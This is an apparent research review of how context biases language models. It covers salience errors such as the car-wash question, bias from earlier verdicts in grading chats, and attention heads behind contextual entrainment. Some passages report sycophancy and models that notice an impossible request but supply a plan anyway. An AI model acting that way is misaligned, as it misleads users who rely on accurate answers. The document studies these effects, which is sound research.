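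The word's position also mattered. Moving the secret from the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions, to the user's message raised accuracy for all five models tested this way, to 94% for DeepSeek. The remark about the sister in the booking chat is also in the user's message, but the comparison is loose because the phrase "your secret word" marks the word as important, unlike a passing remark.

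A tester can apply the design to free text. The assistant writes several trip summaries with the remark and several without it. Readers who don't know which is which see one of each and choose the one that seems to follow a conversation about business class. If they are right much more than half the time over many different requests, the remark is affecting the summaries, even if the word "business" never appears in them.

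### Walking to the car wash

Models can also show *salience bias*, which means giving a conspicuous stated detail more weight than an unstated requirement that should decide the answer. In February 2026, people on social media began asking chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The car has to be there, so the answer is to drive, but many models gave more weight to the short distance and recommended walking.

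Wunderlich asked 53 models the question for *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, a report from the AI company Opper. On the first try, 42 said to walk. In ten later runs, only five models said to drive every time. Opper also had 10,000 people answer, and 71.5% chose to drive. A model can include the relevant fact in its explanation without basing its answer on it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that the user might need to drive the car into the car wash, then recommended walking anyway.

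One question can't show how the distance affects the choice. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, varied it in seven open-weight models. They ended each prompt with "Final:" and calculated

score = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score favours walking. At 100 metres, six models favoured walking in all six wordings of the question. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, favoured driving in every wording. It also chose to drive in 10 of 12 prompts about filling the tank or replacing a flat tyre.

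Li and colleagues then tried 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. As a control, they asked about going to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is close. The last column of the table gives the shortest distance tested at which the model favoured driving to the car wash.

| Model | Coffee shop, 10 m | Car wash, 10 m | Average difference | Drives to the car wash from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
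| Qwen3-4B | 26.7 | 12.8 | −10.1 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.8 | 5.0 | −4.9 | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.8 | 11.8 | −7.1 | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.4 | 4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 6.1 | 2.4 | −2.4 | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.6 | 2.7 | −2.0 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |

The errand does affect the score, since every model is less inclined to recommend walking to the car wash than to the coffee shop. In six of them, however, the difference is too small to outweigh the effect of a short distance. If the need to bring the car decided the answer, the car-wash score would be negative at every distance.

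In Qwen3-8B, the difference between the two errands is 8.8 at 10 metres but averages 4.9, so Li and colleagues are only partly right to describe it as roughly constant. They also argue that GPT-OSS-120B gives the right answer only because it has little preference for walking to begin with, since its car-wash score still falls with distance. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a long distance is another good reason to drive, so the score might also fall in a model that accounted for the need to bring the car.

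GPT-OSS-120B's written answers are better evidence that it doesn't apply the requirement reliably. Wunderlich found that it chose to drive in only one of ten runs. In a broader test by Li and colleagues, its written answers were right 31.7% of the time on questions where an object has to be at the destination. The scores after "Final:" therefore don't predict what it writes when it answers freely.

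Li and colleagues also replaced parts of the prompt. Blanking out the distance, making it vaguer or changing it to 100 kilometres moved every model toward driving. Changing the goal, "get my car washed", had smaller effects, in both directions. This suggests that the distance influenced the answers more than the goal did, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because the prompt still mentioned a "carwashing store" when the goal was blanked out, so the model could easily work out what the user wanted.

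### A word or a rule about distance

In both the car-wash error and the booking error, a detail in the prompt leads to the wrong answer, but the causes are probably different. Both possible answers, "walk" and "drive", are in the car-wash question, so a preference for words already in the context doesn't explain why the models answer "walk". The sweep also includes 100 metres and 100 kilometres, which share a number but lead to different answers, so the models are responding to what the distance means.

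Tang (2026), in *BrainBench*, suggests that models make this error because they have learned from many examples that people walk to nearby places. The error also occurs in questions with no number, such as whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. Eight Claude and GPT models averaged 40% on questions of this type, though the benchmark had only five such questions. The learned rule fits these results better than the influence of a particular word does. In the terms used for the booking error, the mapping from the request to the answer is wrong, so deleting a stray word from the conversation won't fix it.

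Other wording in the prompt can still change how often the rule determines the answer. In Jo's *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), a structured prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on the car-wash question from 0% to 85%. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports 100% accuracy with such a prompt on its own, but only 0% to 30% when it was placed inside a longer prompt.

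### When the requirement doesn't apply

A model that says "drive" may have noticed that the car must be there, or it may just favour driving. Asking about a trip to the car wash to buy a gift card separates the two, because walking is then the sensible answer. Li and colleagues built 100 pairs of this kind, called CORE-100, in which a small edit such as changing "couch" to "lamp" reverses the right choice. They define

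selectivity = P(choice that meets the requirement, when it applies) − P(same choice, when it doesn't)

A model that always gives the safe answer scores 0, and one that always responds correctly to the edit scores 1. The table shows four of the ten models, tested in July 2026, and the people who checked the questions.

| | Requirement applies | Requirement doesn't apply | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
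| DeepSeek V4 Pro | .99 | .12 | .88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | .18 | .82 |
| GPT-5.4 | .92 | .31 | .61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | .80 | .39 | .41 |
| People | .96 | .10 | .87 |

Opus never missed a requirement, but 18% of the time it acted on one that wasn't there. The human figures somewhat overstate how well people do, because Li and colleagues kept only the scenarios on which most of these people agreed.

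Questions like the car wash, in which someone has to bring an object along, remained the hardest. Across the ten models, 73% of answers to these questions were right, and GPT-5.4 got only 47% right. For other kinds of requirement, the share across the ten models was 92% to 100%.

In the booking chat, the user might ask for the cheapest fare and mention that she is bringing her skis. That fare includes only hand luggage, so it doesn't cover the skis. A tester can run the same request with "scarf" in place of "skis". If the assistant adds a hold bag both times, it got the skis right because it tends to add bags.

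### Noticing the problem and answering anyway

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with 1,145 requests to do things that can't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. Each request includes numbers that make it look like a calculation problem. A model passes if it points out the problem and doesn't supply a plan. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest pass rate, 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 45.5%. Eight of the 12 models scored below 30%.

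Wu and colleagues rewrote and selected the requests to make a strong model fail, so these percentages don't show how often models fail in ordinary use. The test also doesn't include GPT-6 Astra. The more useful result is that models passed less often as the number of irrelevant figures in a request increased. This held for all four kinds of impossible request, though requests with more figures may also have been longer or more complicated.

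Some models showed awareness of the problem and answered anyway. Wu and colleagues report that GLM-5.1, a Chinese open-weight model, complied in 86.2% of the cases in which it showed awareness, but this figure excludes the cases in which it showed awareness and refused. Including them lowers the rate to about 56%.

Wu and colleagues then took requests that four models had complied with despite noticing the problem, and asked about the underlying fact without the rest of the task. Each model answered more than 90% of these questions correctly. They conclude that the models have the knowledge they need and that the way the task is presented suppresses it. The experiment supports this for the requests it covers, but the models had already mentioned the problem in their first answers, so it isn't surprising that they knew the fact when asked directly. The experiment provides little evidence about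 requests where the models never noticed anything wrong. Ten of the 12 models failed to notice the problem more often than they noticed it and complied.

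## How earlier answers in a conversation bias later ones

Suppose the user in the invented booking chat first books business-class flights for five colleagues. She then asks for the cheapest seat for herself, and the assistant enters "business" again. This kind of error typically persists when a tester deletes any one of the earlier bookings, because the other four remain, but disappears when the tester removes all five or replaces them with bookings in mixed cabins.

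### Examples in a prompt

In an early account of the problem, *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) studied prompts that teach a task through examples. They gave a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 four labelled sentences from film reviews and asked it to label another. The model tended to choose the label that most of the examples had (*majority-label bias*) and labels near the end of the prompt (*recency bias*). When three positive examples came before a negative one, it labelled nearly 90% of new sentences negative, so recency outweighed the majority. Reordering one set of examples, with no other change, raised accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%.

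When the same model answered factual questions after seeing four example questions with answers, it repeated one of those four answers 50.2% of the time, although one of them was correct only 24.7% of the time. It overused the last example's answer by 16.1 percentage points and the first example's by 8.5. Zhao and colleagues reduced these biases by calibration, a correction to the output probabilities. *BiasICL* (2025) reports majority-label bias in later models that read medical images. These models predicted a positive diagnosis more often when more of the examples had one.

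### Judging items after a run of "yes" or "no"

A model that grades or moderates many items in one chat has its earlier verdicts in the context. *AMEL* (Sid-Ali, 2026) tested how such verdicts affect the next one in 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models answered yes-or-no questions about 63 items, such as whether code was ready for use or a meal was healthy. They judged each item ten times alone and ten times after each kind of history. A history contained 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions with answers that were 90% "no", 90% "yes", or evenly split.

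The measure is

score = P(target answer after the history) − P(target answer alone)

The target is "yes" after a mostly "yes" history and "no" after the other two histories. The average score was −0.054, which is a small effect (d = −0.17, the average divided by the standard deviation of the scores).

Sid-Ali describes the result as a pull toward the earlier answers, stronger when those answers are "no". But a negative score after mostly "no" answers means "no" became less likely. The table converts the scores to changes in the share of "yes".

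| Earlier answers | Average score | Change in "yes", percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | −0.113 | +11.3 |
| Half and half | −0.101 | +10.1 |
| Mostly "yes" | +0.053 | +5.3 |

Other results in the paper support this reading. When GPT-4.1 Nano judged code, the probability of "yes" rose from .13 after both mostly "no" and mostly "yes" histories. It rejected a comment calling a company terrible all ten times when it judged the comment alone, but accepted it all ten times after a mostly "no" history. The models therefore became more likely to answer "yes" after any run of verdicts, by an average of 8.9 points. The overall d understates this increase because it averages falls in "no" with rises in "yes", which partly cancel out.

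Whether negative history has the stronger effect also depends on the baseline. Compared with an empty chat, and ignoring direction, a mostly "no" history moved the answers to an item by 16.9 points on average and a mostly "yes" history by 11.1, a ratio of 1.52. Compared with the half-and-half history, the mostly "yes" history had the larger effect. It lowered the share of "yes" answers by 4.8 points, while the mostly "no" history raised it by 1.2, so both pushed answers away from the earlier ones.

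*Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) reports an effect in the same direction. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 30 research proposals in 200 random orders. It accepted 73.0% of the proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6% of those right after an acceptance. Part of this 6.4-point gap would occur without bias, because each proposal appears only once per run, so the proposals left after a rejection are slightly better on average. For a judge with fixed opinions, this alone would produce a gap of 1/29, or 3.4 points.

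Longer histories had about the same effect as short ones in Sid-Ali's main experiment. In a further test on code with GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B, a cluster of five turns with mostly "no" answers lowered the share of "no" by 36 to 39 points, wherever it appeared in a balanced history of 50 turns. Sid-Ali concludes that five biased turns are enough to produce the effect, but a balanced history of 50 turns without such a cluster lowered the share by about as much in these two models (30 and 45 points), so the five turns may have added nothing.

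When 50 factual questions, such as one about the capital of France, replaced the balanced verdicts in the history, the shift fell from 30 points to 5 in GPT-4.1 Nano and from 45 to 18 in Llama. Extra text alone therefore explains only part of the effect.

The shift was also larger on items where a model was unsure. Sid-Ali measured uncertainty by the entropy of the answers a model gave when it judged the item alone:

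H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the share of "yes" answers. H is 0 when all ten answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. The effect size was −0.15 for items with H = 0 and −0.36 for items with H above 0.72 (a split of 7 to 3 or closer). The paper also gives a correlation of .47 between entropy and the size of the shift, but chance inflates it. If a model is equally likely to answer "yes" or "no", two sets of ten answers differ by about 18 percentage points on average by chance alone.

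### When a small shift matters

Suppose a model passes an essay in 52% of runs when the essay is graded alone. A shift of 5 percentage points against the essay would make "fail" the more common verdict, while an essay that passes 95% of the time would still usually pass after the same shift. In Sid-Ali's experiment, the most common answer changed in 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history. That figure includes some changes that would also occur between two sets of runs without any history.

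Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, explain why a small effect on scores can change many decisions. They assume that the scores follow a normal distribution and that a model passes every item above a threshold. If the threshold is in the middle of the scores, then

share of decisions that change = arccos(1 − D) / π

where D is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the context and not from the items themselves. If D is 1%, a new context changes 4.5% of decisions, and if D is 10%, it changes 14.4%. Ten times the variation thus changes only about three times as many decisions, which also means that even a little variation changes a noticeable number.

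In one test, five open-weight models with 4 to 9 billion parameters graded items in batches of 25. Qwen3-4B, for example, marked a student's correct answer as correct when it graded the answer alone, but as only partly correct in two of three random batches. For short answers and potentially harmful comments, putting the items into new random batches changed 11% to 22% of decisions, 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points more than renaming the items or rewording the instructions did. The models' overall ability to rank the items hardly changed, so an accuracy check could miss the problem. For film-style star ratings of reviews, where the models were rarely uncertain, new batches changed only 2.9% to 3.9% of decisions.

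### Refusals and errors that repeat

Some habits carry over from one reply to the next. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, examined refusals, factual errors and sycophancy, which here means yielding to what the user says about an answer. They built 100 conversations for each combination of model and dataset, using Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For refusals, their measure is

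carry-over = P(refuses | refused last time) + P(answers | answered last time)

On one dataset, models refused 89% of the time after a refusal and 30% of the time after an answer. Carry-over can be measured by adding two rates, which are how often models show a behaviour after a reply that showed it and how often they don't after a reply that didn't. For refusal on this dataset, the sum is 0.89 + 0.70 = 1.59. It would be 1 if the previous reply made no difference. Refusal scored 1.57 on another dataset and had the strongest carry-over of the three behaviours, which averaged 1.31.

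Much of this apparent carry-over probably comes from the similarity of the questions. Simhi and colleagues put similar questions next to each other, and a model that refuses one dangerous request is likely to refuse a similar one even in a new chat. When they shuffled the topics, the average fell to 1.06. They take this as evidence that carry-over needs a coherent conversation, but after the shuffling, neighbouring questions were also no longer similar.

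A better test compares answers to the same question after different kinds of earlier replies. Simhi and colleagues ran this test on Llama and got sums from 1.03 to 1.20. This suggests a real but modest effect, although the earlier questions could still differ. In conversations with similar neighbouring questions, GPT-5 scored between 1.02 and 1.23 on factual errors and sycophancy, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 0.99 and 1.40. Neither model had a refusal test.

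In the open models, carry-over was stronger where the average internal states for the two behaviours were further apart (a rank correlation of .78). Shuffling nearly eliminated carry-over but left this distance about the same, so distance alone is not enough to make a behaviour persist.

### Keeping the assistant's own replies

In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) measured how much a model's accuracy drops when its earlier replies stay in the context. The user revealed each of 48 arithmetic problems over four to nine messages. In one version the model saw all the user's messages and its own replies, and in the other it saw only the user's messages. The table gives the share of problems the model solved at the last turn.

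| Model | User's messages only | With the model's replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | .896 | .688 |
| Llama-4 Scout | .958 | .854 |
| Mistral-7B | .354 | .063 |

Across the three models, 34 attempts succeeded only without the replies and 5 succeeded only with them. The difference for Llama-4 Scout was not statistically significant. The estimates are rough because the test used only 48 problems. For example, the 95% interval for GPT-4o-mini's loss runs from 6 to 35 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024 and Mistral-7B from 2023, so their losses are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

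Mistral's errors look most like the effect of a run of earlier answers. Each reply had to end with either a number or a statement that the model needed more information. When its earlier replies were in the context, Mistral tended to ask for more information even at the last turn, when it had everything it needed. But earlier replies also lengthen the context and may contain mistakes that the model builds on. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) saw errors spread between turns in this way. They also found that replacing earlier replies with one-sentence summaries often preserved quality in real conversations, partly because 36.4% of the users' later messages made sense on their own.

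Repeating a question within the same chat is a poor way to check an answer. Şenol had GPT-4o-mini keep track of things such as budgets and stock over 100 turns. Its accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, while the similarity between its replies to the same message rose from .94 to .98. Şenol didn't run a version with only the user's messages, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the fall in accuracy came from the model's earlier replies.

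### Separating the run from the mention

The tester can vary the run of earlier answers and the mention of a value one at a time. In the booking chat, this gives four versions, all ending with the same request for the cheapest seat. The table shows invented margins of "economy" over "business" for each.

| Five earlier bookings | Unrelated remark | Sister flew business |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed cabins | 3.0 | 2.4 |
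| All business | −0.4 | −1.0 |

Changing the run of earlier answers makes a difference of 3.4, while changing the remark makes a difference of 0.6, so the run causes most of the error. "Business" would still be ahead if the remark were deleted. A mixed run is a better baseline than an empty chat, because Sid-Ali's balanced histories moved the answers almost as much as the mostly "no" histories did.

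A run of business bookings also repeats the word "business", so the loss of 3.4 could come from the word or from the pattern of choices. To separate them, the tester can record the earlier cabins by their airline codes, J for business and Y for economy, and see whether the loss remains. A similar test for yes-or-no judgements is to reverse the question. Sid-Ali asked whether code should be rejected instead of whether it was ready, so that each verdict kept its meaning but switched between "yes" and "no". With 21 items and two models, the results were too uncertain to tell whether the word or the verdict mattered.

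The decisions and the facts in past cases can push a model's answer in opposite directions. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refund and claim requests along with three similar past cases. They chose 65 requests that the model approved in some runs and denied in others. Changing the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve", with the facts fixed, raised approvals by 41.7 percentage points. They then hid the decisions and replaced cases that deserved denial with cases that deserved approval. This lowered approvals by 26.2 points, possibly because the request looked weaker beside stronger cases.

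Swapping whole cases would have shown only the combined effect of the facts and the decisions. In a separate run, where the cases resembled a different request under the same policy, changing the recorded decisions moved approvals by 9 points instead of 43, while the facts still lowered approvals by 22 points. A tester who uses unrelated bookings could therefore miss an effect that appears when the earlier trips closely resemble the new one.

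These past decisions were records supplied to the model, and the requests were deliberately close calls. Xie and Alanwar separated the same two influences in a setting where a model had written the earlier verdicts itself. Replacing only those verdicts with ones from another batch changed 7% to 23% of later decisions, and replacing only the texts of the other items changed 9% to 26%.

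## Which parts of the network carry the effect

In small open-weight models, much of a mentioned word's effect on the answer comes through attention heads. When Niu and colleagues switched off 36 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, naming one country's capital barely raised that city's score as an answer to a question about another country. Researchers disagree about whether the same heads do this for every kind of fact. This is hard to settle, partly because switching heads off has other effects besides removing the influence of the mention.

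### How a head raises the score of an earlier word

How far an attention head raises or lowers a word depends on which positions it attends to and what it writes from each. Leaving aside later layers and some rescaling, its direct effect on the logit of a word w is

effect(w) = Σⱼ aⱼ × c(tⱼ, w)

Here aⱼ is the attention weight on position j, tⱼ is the token at that position, and c(t, w) is how much the head would raise the logit of w if all its weight were on t. In a head that copies, c(t, t) is large. To use invented numbers, suppose such a head puts a weight of 0.3 on "business" in the remark about the sister, and c("business", "business") is 8. The head then adds 2.4 to the logit of "business", although the remark has nothing to do with the request.

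The best-known copying heads are *induction heads*, which complete the pattern A B … A with B. If a text mentions "Ms Okafor" and later reaches "Ms" again, an induction head raises the logit of "Okafor". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two heads in different layers produce this effect. The first records at each position which token came just before it. At the later "Ms", the second uses this record to attend to the position that followed the earlier "Ms", and copies the token there. To identify induction heads in larger models, the paper uses repeated sequences of random tokens and looks for heads that attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raise that token's logit.

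Unlike induction copying, contextual entrainment doesn't need a repeated token A. The logit of "Promotion" rises even when it is the first word of a prompt about mangoes, where no token comes before it for the query to repeat. Niu and colleagues mention a second difference, which is that false statements strengthen entrainment, while induction copying depends little on meaning. That difference is less clear-cut, because Olsson and colleagues also propose a looser kind of induction in which the later A only has to resemble the earlier one. "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is" fits even the strict pattern, since "is" comes right before "Tokyo" and again at the end. Random words therefore separate the two mechanisms better than sentences about similar facts do.

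Some heads reduce copying. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) describes one in GPT-2 Small. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers favour "love", which is already in the text. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". This behaviour accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary web text. A margin loss is therefore the net effect of some heads raising the mentioned word's logit and others lowering it.

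Suppression also complicates ablation. If a researcher switches off the heads that copy "love", the suppressing head has nothing left to suppress and stops lowering the score, so the copying heads look less important than they are. McDougall and colleagues measured this on sentences where Mary gives something to John and the model has to supply "John". After they switched off the main copying heads, two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the compensation by the rest of the network.

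### Searching for the heads

Testing heads one at a time can miss those that matter only in combination. Niu and colleagues searched for a whole set at once:

1. Give every head a switch, and a number that sets how likely the switch is to turn the head off. The model's own weights stay fixed.
2. Run prompts that contain a mention, with the outputs of the switched-off heads set to zero.
3. Calculate a loss that falls as the margin grows and rises with the number of heads switched off.
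4. Adjust the numbers to lower the loss, and repeat.
5. Test the resulting set of heads on prompts that played no part in the search.

Step 4 is awkward because a switch is either on or off. A tiny change in a head's number usually leaves its switch where it was, so it doesn't show which way to adjust the number. The *Gumbel-sigmoid* trick gets around this with a soft version of the switch:

s = σ((ℓ + noise) / τ)

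Here ℓ is the head's adjustable number, σ squashes the result to between 0 and 1, and τ controls how close s usually comes to either end. The model runs with s rounded to 0 or 1, but the search calculates its adjustments as if s had not been rounded. The random noise makes the search try uncertain heads both on and off.

The loss has two parts:

loss = −(margin with the chosen heads off) + λ × (average probability that a head is off)

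(The paper's printed formula appears to penalise heads that stay on, which contradicts its text. The version here follows the text.) Niu and colleagues set λ to 1 and averaged over 1,024 heads, so switching off one more head adds only about 0.001 to the penalty. In principle, the search will switch off any head whose removal raises the margin by more than that, whether or not the head copies anything. Nothing in the objective makes the search stop once the margin returns to what it was without the mention.

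Liu and Chu changed the loss to limit this. Their version applies the softplus function, ln(1 + eˣ), to the difference between the log-probability of the sentence in the context and that of the model's own earlier answer. Softplus flattens gradually, so the pressure on the search weakens but doesn't stop once the model prefers its own answer, although they write that the search halts at that point. Another term penalizes changes to the model's next-token probabilities when the prompt contains only the query.

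### Results for capital cities

The next table shows average logits in Llama-3.1-8B for questions about capitals, with and without a sentence about another country's capital. The last row gives the mentioned city's average rank among all possible next tokens.

| | All heads on, no mention | All heads on, mention | 36 heads off, no mention | 36 heads off, mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right city | 19.51 | 20.68 | 19.49 | 21.21 |
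| Mentioned city | 8.75 | 12.99 | 7.87 | 8.01 |
| Margin | 10.76 | 7.69 | 11.62 | 13.20 |
| Rank of mentioned city | 1,757 | 37.5 | 1,707 | 1,290 |

The mention raises the other city's logit by 4.24 with all heads on, but by only 0.14 with the 36 heads off. This is strong evidence that these heads produce most of the rise, either directly or through later parts of the network.

The right city had an average rank of 1.00 in all four versions, so the result isn't evidence that answers were repaired. The test was also narrow, since the data cover 24 countries and the test set is a tenth of the material. The test set therefore either contains two or three countries or reuses countries from the search in new pairs.

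The model comes closer to a real error when it is asked for Nigeria's capital after the false statement that Germany's capital is Moscow. With the heads off, "Berlin" falls from second place to 53rd and "Moscow" from fourth to 68th, and the right answer's margin over "Berlin" grows from 0.86 to 7.54.

Niu and colleagues describe the side effects as small to negligible, a description that fits the averages better than it fits individual tasks. On ten subjects from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, average accuracy fell from 56.3% to 55.5%, but accuracy on virology fell from 51.2% to 46.3%. On spelling correction and translation, taught through examples in the prompt, the model's first choice was right less often, by 0.6 to 3.6 percentage points. Two-digit addition improved slightly.

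On the 15 kinds of fact, asked without any mention, the right answer came first 56.0% of the time on average before the ablation and 55.0% after it. But the rate fell from 72.0% to 54.5% for the countries of landmarks and rose from 37.0% to 60.3% for national languages. Niu and colleagues consider first choices too unstable, since several answers may be correct, and prefer to count right answers in the top three. But for the ablated model, their top-three figure equals their top-ten figure in all 15 relations. This would mean that almost no right answers ranked between fourth and tenth, so the top-three figures may contain an error.

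### Different heads for each relation?

The search found a different set of heads for each relation, from 30 heads for national languages to 110 for product makers. Niu and colleagues conclude that entrainment heads are specific to a relation rather than general to the model. They also tested the other relations with the capitals heads switched off, but those results could be interpreted another way. The no-mention margins in the table come from their full data, except for capitals, and the other margins come from the test sets.

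| Relation | Heads found | No mention | Mention | Own heads off | Capitals heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | 36 | 10.76 | 7.69 | 13.20 | 13.20 |
| Largest city | 33 | 10.73 | 8.68 | 13.35 | 13.27 |
| Continent of a landmark | 52 | 5.69 | 2.51 | 9.14 | 8.14 |
| Constellation of a star | 72 | 5.74 | 1.07 | 8.87 | 5.95 |
| Maker of a product | 110 | 9.16 | 3.62 | 16.47 | 7.42 |
| Tool for a task | 66 | 9.17 | 4.70 | 12.31 | 6.53 |

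The capitals heads raised the margin in all 14 other relations. On average, they raised it about half as much as each relation's own heads did, with nearly the full effect for largest cities and about a quarter for tools. Some of the shortfall may come from the number of heads in each set, since the set for makers of products has three times as many as the capitals set.

Repeated searches further weaken the case for separate heads. Niu and colleagues ran the capitals search five more times and found between 60 and 96 heads each time, compared with 36 in the first search. Any two runs shared between 32% and 55% of the heads that either had found. They rightly point out that chance would give only 3% to 5%. But since two searches on the same relation can differ in about half of the heads or more, finding different sets for two relations doesn't show that the relations use different mechanisms.

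Liu and Chu looked directly for common heads. They ran the search on 16 relations in base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, then kept the heads that at least half of the searches in a model had switched off. These *shared heads* make up 2% to 4% of each model's heads. The table gives averages over the six models. Entrainment here is the rise per token in the log-probability of the whole context sentence, and accuracy is measured on free answers.

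| Heads switched off | Entrainment | Accuracy without the sentence (%) | Accuracy with it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | 77.5 | 60.7 |
| Random | 2.01 | 73.4 | 58.8 |
| Each relation's own | 0.05 | 70.7 | 62.1 |
| Shared | 1.11 | 75.2 | 64.5 |

Switching off the shared heads removes only about half of the effect, but it does less damage than switching off the relation-specific heads and leaves the model more accurate after a distracting sentence. The gain of 3.8 points is modest, less than a quarter of the accuracy lost to the sentence. The damage also varies, and in the base version of Gemma, switching off the shared heads lowered accuracy without a distracting sentence by 8.7 points.

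Two features of the design limit what this shows about the dispute. Liu and Chu tested the shared heads on the same 16 relations they used to identify them, so we don't know how well the heads would work on other relations. They also scored whole sentences, which lets ordinary induction affect the score. Once the model has written "Paris", an induction head will make "is" more likely because the context already contains "Paris is". Some of the shared heads may therefore be induction heads, and the measure doesn't isolate the effect seen with random words.

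### What transfers between relations

Zheng and Shi tested transfer more thoroughly. They ran the search separately on each of 19 relations in Llama-3.1-8B, took the 80 heads with the highest scores, and switched them off on every relation. To compare relations with different margin losses, they use *normalised recovery*:

recovery = (margin with the mention and heads off − margin with the mention) / margin loss

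In the invented booking example, the remark lowered the margin from 3.0 to −0.7, a loss of 3.7. If switching off some heads raises the margin to 2.0, recovery is 2.7 / 3.7 = 0.73. A recovery of 1 means the margin is back at 3.0.

In the next table, a family is one of their four groups of relations, such as attributes. Some relations are easier to repair than others regardless of which heads are turned off, so they also subtracted the average recovery for each target relation. In the last column, zero therefore means average recovery for that target.

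| Heads found on | Rise in the margin | Recovery compared with the target's average |
|---|---|---|
| The same relation | 4.72 | +0.512 |
| Another relation in the same family | 3.16 | +0.069 |
| A relation in a different family | 2.80 | −0.054 |

Heads found on an unrelated kind of fact still produce about 60% of the rise that a relation's own heads do. The rise in the last row would be close to zero if each relation had its own mechanism, and the three rows would be nearly equal if all relations used exactly the same heads. A relation's own heads produce a much larger rise than heads found on any other relation. Whether the other relation belongs to the same family matters much less. The 95% interval for the same-family advantage runs from 0.003 to 0.236, so the advantage may be close to zero.

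Zheng and Shi conclude that each relation's set mixes a shared component with heads that matter more for particular relations. They also searched for a single set of 80 heads using all the relations together. This set had an average recovery of 1.464, slightly above the 1.404 for the relations' own sets. It shared an average of 33 heads with each relation's own set, compared with about 6 expected by chance. They found similar patterns in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

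The average overlap of 33 heads is much better evidence than their finding that 75 of the 80 shared heads appear in at least one relation's own set. With 19 sets of 80 heads out of 1,024, about 63 of the shared heads would appear in at least one even if every set were chosen at random.

Another result suggests that the shared heads are effective but not essential. When Zheng and Shi excluded all 80 of them and used the next 80 from each family's ranking, they still recovered nearly all of the loss, with an average recovery of 0.959. The choice of heads does matter, since recovery was only 0.082 for heads that the separate searches rarely chose and slightly negative for random ones.

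This kind of redundancy is common. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues, including Niu (2026), searched GPT-2 for two sets of connections that could each do the Mary-and-John task alone, and penalised the second set for overlapping with the first. Both scored 100%, although they shared only 4.1% of their connections. The search method also affects which components are found. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) applied two methods to the same task and found that 23% of the components selected by either method were selected by both. When they applied one of those methods to two different tasks, the overlap was 56%. Their components include whole blocks other than attention heads, so the figures don't carry over directly to entrainment heads. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports average overlaps of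 30% to 66% between the connections found on variants of a single task.

So overlap between lists of heads is poor evidence for either side. The transfer tests are better evidence, and they favour Zheng and Shi's mixed account over strictly separate heads. Even Niu and colleagues' results with the capitals heads fit the mixed account.

A search on one relation seems to pick up heads that the model needs for recalling facts, and a search across many relations seems to filter some of them out. On factual questions without a mention, the unmodified model had the right answer in its top three 82.9% of the time. This figure was 84.1% with the shared heads switched off and 78.5% on average with a single relation's heads switched off. Switching off the heads found on capitals lowered the figure for constellations from 85.6% to 41.7%.

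### Why recovery can exceed 1

A recovery of 1.464 means that the margin ended up higher than it had been without the mention, so the ablation did more than undo the distraction. This happened for all 15 relations that Niu and colleagues tested. For the capitals in the first table, the margin was 10.76 without the mention and 13.20 with the mention and the heads off. For the makers of products, it was 9.16 without the mention and 16.47 with the mention and the heads off.

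For capitals, the four margins split the excess of 2.44 into two parts. Switching off the heads raises the margin by 0.86 even when the prompt mentions no other city. The remaining 1.58 is the effect of the added sentence when the heads are off. The sentence still indicates that the query calls for a capital, which raises the right city by 1.72, but it no longer raises the mentioned city much. The 1.58 is a desirable improvement. The 0.86 is unrelated to the mention, and a tester can find it only by also switching off the heads on prompts that mention no other city.

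Zheng and Shi's averages suggest that nearly all of their excess is of the first kind. The shared heads raised the margin by 4.90 after a mention, which is 1.04 more than the average loss of 3.86. They also raised it by 0.99 without a mention (the paper lists this as a "clean harm" of −0.990). Subtracting that general rise leaves 3.91, almost exactly the average loss. The shared heads therefore seem to account for about all of the distraction, rather than 146% of it.

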